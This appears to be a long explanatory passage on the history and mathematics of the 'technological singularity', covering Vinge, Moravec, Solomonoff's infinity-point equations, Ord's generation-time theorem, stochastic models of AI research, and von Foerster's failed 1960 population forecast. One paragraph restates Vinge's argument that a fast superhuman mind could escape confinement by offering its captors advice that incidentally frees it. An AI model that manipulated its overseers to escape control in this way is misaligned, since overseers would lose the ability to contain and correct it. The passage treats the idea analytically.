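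The two 1978 essays also contain most of Good's argument. Moravec expected people to employ intelligent machines as programmers and engineers, "with the task of optimizing the software and hardware" that make up the machines themselves. Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last, and humans would be "simply outclassed". He thought that competitors would overtake any country that opted out. He described the future beyond this point at length and did not think it was hidden. His description included robot factories in the asteroids, surgeons who move a mind into a computer one clump of neurons at a time, and people who merge their memories.

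### Vinge's three claims

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column a "fling at the Singularity". He wrote in it that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which people could no longer understand the world. He thought the idea already troubled science fiction writers, because they needed a nuclear war in between to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

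In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found another way round the problem. The characters travel forward in time inside a stasis field, a bubble where time stands still. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, they have to solve a murder on an Earth that an evolving humanity has long since left behind. Vinge could therefore leave out the event itself. The guest editor of the magazine that printed his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read the novel.

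Vinge gave the full argument in that essay, which he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The essay makes three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of whether the others are.

First, the cause is different. In Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, ever faster progress leads to the singularity. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He named four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought links between people and computers were probably an easier way than AI alone, because the hardest problems of building a mind have already been solved in human beings.

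Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended, but he had little basis for it apart from hardware, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, which is close to Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of progress, closing these gaps would take 15 and 50 years, respectively. Vinge also expected the software to be difficult and to arrive only when hardware was well beyond the human level, which makes the hardware dates less reliable as a forecast of the event.

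He said what would count against his prediction. If neurons were that powerful, or if machines could not think at all, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. Computers would become very powerful without a runaway, and the result would look much like Stent's golden age.

Vinge's second claim is that the change would be fast. Natural selection tests new designs through the survival of actual animals. People can test ideas in their heads, and can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way, and they would also design better machines, "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge thought that developments once expected in a million years might happen within a century, and that the change itself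 could take days or months.

The argument is strongest where the speed of thinking limits progress. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one still has to wait a year for the result of a year-long experiment, unless it already knows enough to simulate the outcome. The shape of the growth curve is also unclear. Vinge calls it "an exponential runaway", but if each round of improvement is proportionally as large as the last and takes less time, growth is faster than exponential. He gives no equation to settle this, although Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had published one in 1985.

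The third claim is that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. Vinge gave this as the reason for the name in an interview that *Wired* published in 1995, excerpted by Elon University, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### Horizons and singularities

The 1983 column describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A black hole has both a horizon and a singularity, and they limit knowledge in different ways. The horizon only blocks the view from outside. General relativity still works there, so a physicist outside can calculate what will happen to a probe for some time after it falls in. At the singularity the theory breaks down, and no one, inside or outside, can use it to calculate what happens.

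Vinge uses one image, the black hole, for both a singularity and a horizon. A black hole's singularity is at its centre, but its horizon makes it impenetrable to an outside observer. In the 1993 essay, the "opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers felt corresponds to the horizon, and the "point where our old models must be discarded" corresponds to the singularity. The magazine's guest editor wrote of a metaphorical "event horizon".

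The comparison with a black hole's horizon adds little, since nobody can see any part of the future. An observer can also stay outside a black hole, whereas everyone who lives long enough will find out what the future holds. People forecast next week quite well without seeing it, because they have models of how the world works. If the arrival of superhuman intelligence is special, it must be because those models fail.

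That makes the singularity the better part of the comparison, but it still fits only loosely. In general relativity, the point where the equations stop working can be found from the equations themselves. Vinge observes that existing models of society are based on the assumption that humans are its most intelligent agents, but he has no equation for history that breaks down when machines overtake people. His observation is a good reason to distrust those models, but it doesn't show that every other model fails as well.

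### What a superhuman mind would hide

Vinge's reason for the third claim, given in the *Locus* interview, is that "the creative impetus would not be from us". He is right about particular ideas, because anyone who could work out in advance exactly what a superhuman mind would invent would have invented it first. Moravec had defined computing in a similar way, saying that a device computes for a given observer only to the extent that the observer cannot predict what it will do. By this definition, a pocket calculator does no real computing for someone who can work out the answer sooner in their head.

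The calculator example also shows how much can remain predictable. Someone who cannot multiply 4,871 by 3,962 in their head can still be confident that the calculator will get it right, and that the answer will end in 2 and be a little under 20 million. Similarly, people might have no idea how a superhuman engineer will improve solar panels, but they can still expect the panels to get better if that is the engineer's aim, and never to give out more energy than they receive. These forecasts rely on the machine's aims, its abilities and the laws of physics. Its aims may be very hard to know, but that is a separate problem from its intelligence, and a superhuman mind would be much easier to predict if its aims were known.

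So total unpredictability does not follow from superhuman intelligence, and Vinge doesn't write as if it did. He predicts that superhuman minds will exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that parts of a self could be copied and merged. He considers the physical extinction of humanity possible, and expects some machines of human ability to do routine work inside larger minds. If the future were completely unknowable, he could not say any of this, or even that the human era would be over.

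His best-argued prediction is that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. Imagine being confined by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. One week of their time is about 19,000 years of yours, so you would surely find some piece of "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and one that is also better in kind "strongly superhuman". The argument sets a lower bound: if the weak kind could escape, the strong kind could too. Nobody has to understand a strongly superhuman mind to reach this conclusion. (The argument does assume that thinking for long enough will always reveal a way out, which is doubtful if the captors can simply refuse to listen.)

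For everything else, Vinge admits he has "only analogies to point to". He relies most on the rise of humans among the animals. Humans would be to the new minds as rabbits, robins or chimpanzees are to humans. He adds that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach any human insight, even after a thousand years. By implication, more time and effort would not help people understand minds of the strong kind.

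Accepting this depends on whether the step from human to superhuman is like the step from animal to human. Unlike dogs, people have physics, economics and a concept of a mind cleverer than their own, and they can write down what they do not understand and pass it on. A creature that can reason in general terms may be able to follow any explanation, given enough time. Or people may have blind spots as large as a dog's and be unable to notice them for that reason. A single earlier transition is not enough evidence to decide between these possibilities.

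Even if the analogy is correct, some things would still be predictable. A chimpanzee could never have predicted the chainsaw, but a biologist told only that one species was about to become much better than all others at obtaining food and land could have predicted that many of the others would lose their habitat. The analogy therefore supports a worrying forecast, though only in outline.

Vinge's novels better support a narrower claim, that an author can't convincingly portray a mind far above their own. In *Marooned in Realtime* the superhuman minds are already gone. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), as SF Encyclopedia describes it, the laws of physics vary across the galaxy, and godlike intelligence is possible only in an unknowable outer region. Both plots keep such minds largely out of sight so that there is still a story to tell. By 2005 Vinge was presenting the future as a set of "what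 if" scenarios, and in a talk that year he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Scenarios are a sensible way to deal with great uncertainty, but they would be pointless if nothing could be known about the future.

### The history of the word

The earliest example of "singularity" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is Vinge's *Omni* column of January 1983, and the dictionary's editors are still looking for an older one. This is fairly good evidence that Vinge introduced the word to science fiction, but someone may have used it in a similar sense before him. The dictionary's definition begins with the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, and mentions machines that outpace human intelligence only as a special case. There is a strong case that Ulam used the word in this broader sense in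 1958, 25 years before the column. Vinge may have chosen the word independently, since he remembered looking for precursors when he prepared his 1993 essay, ten years after the column.

The next example in the dictionary is from April 1989. In a story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains that the singularity is a time, envisioned by Vinge, when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits Vinge but leaves out his main point, the arrival of superhuman minds, and describes what Toffler had called future shock. By 1994, a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* was making fun of people who talked excitedly about the singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. In 1997 the Australian writer Damien Broderick referred to "a technological singularity, as it's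 been termed", and expected it around 2050 or perhaps 2030.

Most of the parts of the concept are older than these two decades, as a comparison of the main authors shows.

| Author | Minds beyond the human level | Runaway | Unforeseeable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, on von Neumann (1958) | not mentioned | accelerating progress | life cannot go on in its familiar form |
| Good (1965) | yes | yes, machines design machines | not claimed |
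| Toffler (1970) | not needed | yes, through human inventors | no, people can prepare |
| Moravec (1978) | yes, with dates | yes, machines design machines | no, he describes it in detail |
| Vinge (1993) | yes, as the cause | yes, machines design machines | yes |

Moravec contributed a timetable that others could check. In the 1980s, Vinge applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism and made unpredictability part of its meaning. The word can mislead, because "singularity" suggests a mathematical result and Vinge's argument contains no mathematics. It best fits his third claim, which is the least well supported of the three, while most later forecasts depend on the first two.

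## Solomonoff's 1985 "infinity point" and the effect of delay

Ray Solomonoff had already published two equations that together reach infinity on a definite date, while Vinge's essay had no such equations. Solomonoff had trained as a physicist. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) recounts that he attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name, and that in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction. His paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) combined a timetable for machine intelligence with a calculation of what would follow.

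### The milestones

| Milestone | Event | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
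| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | a few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with roughly the capacity of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | calculated from the equations |

Solomonoff considered B the main bottleneck because too few people worked on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs built on the rules of a single field) was drawing graduate students away from it. Under the range he thought more likely for B, Milestone E could arrive between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s.

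Getting from Milestone E to Milestone F is a matter of copying the machine. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies of a Milestone E machine would match them. Training the first machine would be expensive, but copying its memory to the next would cost very little.

### Two equations and a date

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff's equations are:

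dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when a dollar buys more computing. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would double x every four years, which makes a = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Neither equation produces an infinity alone. If x stayed constant, c would grow in a straight line, and if c stayed at 1 in the second equation, both quantities would grow no faster than exponentially. To combine them, write the second equation as dx/dt = acx and multiply both sides by R. Since Rx is dc/dt, this gives d(Rx)/dt = ac × dc/dt, and the right-hand side is the rate of change of ac²/2. So Rx and ac²/2 always differ by the same amount. At the start, when x and c are both 1, that amount is R − a/2. Therefore:

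dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so c closely follows the p = 2 hyperbola and becomes infinite at a finite date. Any positive R starts the process. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. The exact integral gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, a difference too small to matter here.

Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the infinity point by only 17 years, because human researchers keep making computing cheaper in the meantime, so even a small budget eventually buys a lot of it.

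Solomonoff also worked out an example in dollars. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036. This assumes that Milestone E has been reached by the time the spending begins, because otherwise the money would buy fast computers that cannot do research.

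The date of the infinity point is very sensitive to the price trend. Moravec estimated that the cost of electronics fell tenfold every five years, which is a halving every 18 months. At that rate, the thousandfold fall takes 15 years instead of 40, and the infinity point follows 5.6 years later, in 2005 or 2006, thirty years earlier than at the slower rate.

### Where the equations break down

Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite, because infinities of this kind in science, he wrote, usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those he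 had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, and he counted this growth as Milestone G. In his example, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size at year 9.8, and a hundred times at year 10.9, six weeks before the infinity point. With a hundred times as many researchers, the cost of computing would have to halve every 15 days. It is hard to see how anyone could design, manufacture and install new hardware that fast.

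Another weakness of the second equation is its assumption that a community of constant size would keep halving costs every four years. Ord points out that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, has needed more and more labour and capital to continue. If so, a constant workforce would have achieved less over time, and the equation overstates what each extra researcher adds.

A similar dispute arose over a later model in Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), in which computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. In a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), the programmer Hal Finney objected to this kind of calculation. He thought the proportionality was unlikely to last, because returns would diminish and a growing number of computers and people would be harder to coordinate. Moravec conceded that his first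 assumption, that speed grows exponentially with knowledge, was too optimistic, but he found that much weaker assumptions also produced a singularity. The model still reaches infinity if total computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, for instance because computers become both faster and more numerous. So diminishing returns prevent the infinity only if they are strong enough.

Solomonoff also questioned two of his own estimates at the end of the paper. A machine with the power of a brain might cost three to ten times as much as he had guessed. With costs halving every four years, that would delay the date by 6 to 13 years. But he had probably overestimated the machinery needed to match the scientific community by at least the same factor. Like Good in 1962, he thought machines could share their thoughts far better than people can, so a machine ten times as big might do far more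 than ten times as much science. He had no measurements for either correction and noted only that they have opposite effects.

Solomonoff thought that a scientific community enlarged a hundredfold would produce a century of discoveries in a year, as if relativity, cars, aeroplanes, rockets, fusion bombs and computers had all appeared within twelve months. He used Toffler's term "future shock" for the social effect. Unlike Vinge, he expected people to become better at foreseeing the future, because intelligent machines would have better models of society and more computing power to run them. But he recognised that publishing a forecast can change people's behaviour and so make the forecast false, and that some forecasts may have no version that stays true once it is public.

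### Generation time

In Solomonoff's equations, progress feeds back instantly, so a new machine starts making computing cheaper as soon as it is bought. Real feedback loops take time. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions (where delayed neutrons lengthen it). When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which people barely notice. For an AI that helps to build its successor, one step could take months or years.

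In a simple version of the model, which Ord credits to Solomonoff, digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the computers' speed becomes infinite.

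If no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to build and test the new machines, speed remains finite at every date. The two versions match for the first 3.75 years, when speed reaches 16 times its starting level. After that, speed in the delayed version doubles every three months, which is sixteenfold growth every year. It is 32 times the starting level at year 4, when speed in the first version becomes infinite, and 512 times at year 5. Anyone watching only the speed could not tell the two versions apart before year 3.75, but an engineer who knew how long it takes to build a machine could have predicted that they would diverge.

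The table applies the same change to Solomonoff's own example with R = 0.1. It gives the date when the community reaches a hundred times its original size if the cost of computing cannot halve faster than a given limit.

| Shortest possible halving time | Hundredfold community |
|---|---|
| no limit | year 10.9 |
| three months | year 11.2 |
| one year | year 13.7 |
| four years (no acceleration) | year 29.7 |

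The date of milestone G therefore hardly depends on the infinity, or on hardware that improves every two weeks. Shortening the halving time from four years to one brings it forward by 16 years, while removing every remaining limit brings it forward by less than three more. So the doubtful part of the forecast is whether machine researchers could make computing improve four times as fast as before.

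### Ord's theorem

Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Suppose each trip round a loop takes exactly one year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The doubling time falls from twelve months in the first year to about one month in the fifth, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Yet A never becomes infinite, because each year contains only one step, which adds a finite amount. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², with the same starting value and time in years, A becomes infinite after one year.

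Ord proves a general result for loops of this kind. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it produces. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite;
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the rounds' times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum but the gains have an infinite one, A passes every level before that total time is up.

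The gains do not have to grow. A loop that adds 1 each round reaches infinity if its rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on. Two of Ord's examples, with some numbers added, show that exceeding one condition can't make up for failing to meet the other. In the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. A starts at 1 and has 620 digits after 25 months, but there is no singularity because the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite sum. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A has risen by only about 516 at year 100, but it becomes infinite after about 100.6 years because the times have a finite sum.

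The first loop is the more explosive one by any practical standard. The second reaches infinity only by completing about 10^224 rounds in its first century, with the last of them far shorter than any physical process. The theorem is correct, but whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic its growth would be over any period people care about.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

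In the smooth equations, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time only within a narrow range of returns. The simplest example, dA/dt = A log A, might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through a series of such equations and found that a factor of 1 + log A gives no singularity but the square of that factor does. The next table applies his equations to a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 7% a year.

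| dA/dt | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 50 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07A | 2.01 | 2.66 | 33 | never |
| 0.07A(1 + log A) | 2.76 | 5.28 | 9 × 10¹³ | never |
| 0.07A(1 + log A)² | 10.3 | 2 × 10²¹ | no value | year 14.3 |
| 0.07A² | 3.33 | 50 | no value | year 14.3 |

Kurzweil preferred double exponential growth partly because it fit past trends, according to *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book.

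If the loop is smooth, it would take some luck for the returns to fall in this range, because slightly stronger returns give a singularity and slightly weaker ones give exponential growth or less. With a minimum generation time, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite, even where a smooth equation would reach infinity. Ord calls this finite but faster-than-exponential growth the default.

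Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited range can't show in advance whether a singularity will occur without strong assumptions about the rest of the range. The outcome depends on returns and generation times at every level of intelligence, and stronger returns later can make up for weak ones earlier. He still counts strong measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests requiring leading AI laboratories to report their generation times. That seems sensible, since a laboratory can time a training run directly but has no agreed scale for intelligence.

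Ord expects generation times to reach a floor. Some loops are very quick. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it (its "scaffold") in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and would soon run out of useful changes. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. He sketches an explosion that begins with steady progress and passes through three further phases:

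0. Human researchers produce exponential growth at the usual pace.
1. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises.
2. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again, at a much faster pace.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

Only phase 1 is faster than exponential, and someone who fitted a hyperbola to it would wrongly predict that A becomes infinite. Phase 2 requires each round to multiply A by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would become linear. The ceiling in phase 3 could come from the limits of intelligence, or from much lower limits, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. The mathematics doesn't determine how high the plateau is or how long the earlier phases last, so the sketch is compatible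 with either a transformation of society or a modest speed-up. Ord notes that even if the shape of the curve didn't change, running AI research ten times as fast could be dangerous, because a decade of progress would arrive every year.

### Random discoveries and fixed delays

All of these models give a single date for each set of inputs, but discoveries come at irregular intervals. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues worked out how this irregularity affects the date. In their model, every new idea multiplies the quality of AI software, A, by some factor. The wait for the next idea is random. Because the software does the research, the average wait gets shorter as A rises if the returns are high enough.

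The return to research effort is r = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra research labour adds to progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research is fully automated and ideas are small, the model follows dA/dt = gA^p with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.

Li and colleagues prove that chance does not change this threshold. If r is above 1, A is certain to become infinite in finite time, and if r is 1 or less, it never does. Bad luck can delay the infinity but can't prevent it, because the expected waits shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The proof covers only ideas that are independent of one another and always improve the software.

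The date, however, can vary widely. Li and colleagues illustrate this with r = 1.386, a value from another paper's estimates for AI research, and an initial growth rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The random model gives a range of dates that depends on the size of each idea.

| Improvement per idea | Average date (months) | Middle 90% of dates (months) | Chance within a year |
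|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When ideas are small, A grows through many of them, and short and long waits largely cancel out, but when ideas are large, one long wait near the beginning can delay the whole process. If each idea doubles A and the next is expected in a month, the infinity point is 4.2 months away on average, and the middle 90% of cases range from 2.1 to 7.1 months. If the next idea is expected in a day, the same figures apply in days. As the date approaches, the uncertainty therefore shrinks in absolute terms but remains just as large relative to the time left.

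Large ideas also make acceleration harder to notice in time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea arrive, knows the initial rate exactly, and has to decide once, with at most a 5% chance of error, whether progress is steady or accelerating in a specified way. With 1% improvements, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the infinity. With doublings, the observer needs only nine ideas, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. A real observer would do worse, since nobody has a complete record of ideas or knows the initial rate exactly. If r is also unknown and could lie arbitrarily close to 1, the average wait is infinite, even if r is certain to be above 1.

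In a separate version of the model, Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between improving the software and putting it to work. A then never becomes infinite, however short the delay and however high r is. With a delay of three months, for example, the AI researchers at work in any quarter all run on software that existed when the quarter began. Their number is therefore limited in advance, and they can make only a finite amount of progress each quarter. Li and colleagues prove this result both for smooth progress and for ideas that arrive at random.

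Growth with a delay can still be enormous. In the smooth version, with a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had reached a thousand times its starting level by then, it would reach a million times the starting level 6.4 months later, and a trillion times 6.4 months after that. Physical limits would presumably stop this growth long before its difference from a true infinity mattered. The proof also requires all feedback to pass through the delay, so it does not apply to a system with a second, instantaneous loop. No physical loop is instantaneous, but some, like an AI's changes to its own scaffold, take only seconds, and a delay that short would hardly slow growth at first.

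## Hyperbolic curves fitted to human history

Solomonoff calculated his infinity point from assumptions about machines that nobody had built. Twenty-five years earlier, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students had calculated one from two thousand years of population figures. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) found that world population had followed a hyperbola that would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so we can compare the forecast with the actual population.

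### The doomsday equation

Biologists often model a growing population as a contest for limited food. Each additional fruit fly in a milk bottle leaves less for the others, so growth slows as numbers rise, and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, and with enough communication the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at producing food and avoiding hazards, and its growth rate would rise with its size:

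growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and the constants a₀ and k are estimated from the data. Multiplying both sides by N gives the number of people added each year, which is the equation dA/dt = gA^p with A = N and p = 1 + 1/k.

The team collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and tried to weed out figures that one author had copied from another. A least-squares fit, which left out the 1958 figure, gave

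N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically lie within about 7% of this curve. The fitted k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, so p is 2.01, almost exactly the p = 2 hyperbola. The paper introduces the growth rate as a "weak function" of population, but this is a strong one, since a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about half of the time left. (The paper puts the fraction at 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

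Followers of Thomas Malthus expected famine to stop such growth. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so technology would probably go on feeding people for at least three more generations. They concluded that people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. With the paper's figure for the Earth's land area, there would still be a square metre per person until about 11 hours before the fitted curve reached infinity.

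It is hard to tell how seriously the prediction was meant. The date had a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, so naming a Friday the 13th was showmanship. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never acknowledged the showmanship in print. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal, and only then learned that the letter was a joke. But the paper also seriously proposes a "peoplo-stat", some mechanism for keeping the population at a chosen level, which in 1960 would have meant halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family.

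### The demographers' objections

The argument in *Science* went on for years. Umpleby's list in *Papers on World Population* includes letters from 1961, a further reply by the authors in 1962, and follow-ups from 1975 and 1987. One objection, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), was that the equation ignored practical limits on how quickly people can multiply.

Birth rates limit how long a population can follow the fitted curve. The curve's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it passes 5% in 2007 and 10% around the end of 2016. Countries with very high birth rates have about 50 births a year for every thousand people, so even if nobody ever died, their populations would grow by only 5% a year. Demographers could therefore have predicted in 1960 that the curve would fail by about 2007, whatever happened to food supplies or contraception. A newborn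 girl also cannot have children for well over a decade, and by Ord's theorem this minimum generation time alone prevents the population from becoming infinite in a finite time.

These limits rule out an infinite population but not the acceleration before it, and they don't refute von Foerster and his coauthors' proposal to deliberately slow population growth. The two sides also disagreed about method. Demographers project a population from assumptions about future births and deaths, and they tended to assume that growth would stabilize. Von Foerster and his coauthors replied that this left out people's ability to increase their resources by communicating.

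IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the hyperbola was closer to the actual world population than many demographic projections were. In 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*.

### How the forecast failed

The table compares the curve, at the middle of each year, with the actual population. Johansen and Sornette give the dates for populations of three to six billion in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The 2011 figure comes from Deakin's *The Population Explosion* (2012), and the 2026 figure from HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. The last two columns show the average annual growth since the row above.

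| Year | Actual (billions) | Curve (billions) | Actual growth | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 479 | 1.1% | 28% |

World population was above von Foerster's curve until the early 1990s. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) dates the crossing to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still above it in 1994. The difference is unimportant because the uncertainty in world population estimates exceeds a year's growth.

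Comparing growth rates instead of population totals reveals the failure much sooner, and could have shown in the 1980s that the equation no longer fit. On a hyperbola the growth rate must keep rising, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by UA.News. Between 1974 and 1987 it was clearly below the curve's rate. The population was still above the curve in 1987 only because it had grown faster than the curve before the mid-1970s and had not yet lost that lead.

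### Why two thousand years of data gave no warning

Hyperbolic population growth depends on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas lead to more food and better medicine, and more children survive, which adds more people. The last step failed when people who became richer and healthier began to have fewer children. The global fertility rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to UA.News. This is close to the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had called for, but it took decades and came from the decisions of individual couples. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because earlier high birth rates left many young adults who are now having children. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, HeadTopics reports.

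Almost all the data in the fit came from centuries in which prosperity meant more surviving children. The data could show the feedback loop's average strength, but contained almost no information about when it would stop. A closer fit would not have helped predict that. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), a simple hyperbola accounts for 99.91% of the variation in world population between the years 1 and 1973, even though the growth rate had already peaked by 1973.

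There was a warning in figures for single countries. French birth rates had been falling since about 1800, and by the 1930s they were low in most of the industrial world. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals in order to reduce the effects of migration and local fluctuations. This was a reasonable choice for estimating a long trend, but it also hid the countries where the trend had already changed. (The physicist Sergei Kapitza later compared this change, the demographic transition, to a phase transition.)

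The authors thought their date was fairly safe because they had to extend the record by only 4%. That figure is measured in years, but doublings matter more for growth, and the curve doubles about five times between the year 1 and 1958 and infinitely many times between 1958 and 2026. They also calculated that, with the same equation and the evidence of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and the authors to within ten. As a share of the time left, these errors are about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about 15% for Napoleon and the authors. The century and a half of data after Napoleon had therefore brought hardly any relative improvement. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model of random discoveries, where the uncertainty stays in proportion to the time remaining. All these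 margins leave out the main risk, which was that the equation would not hold.

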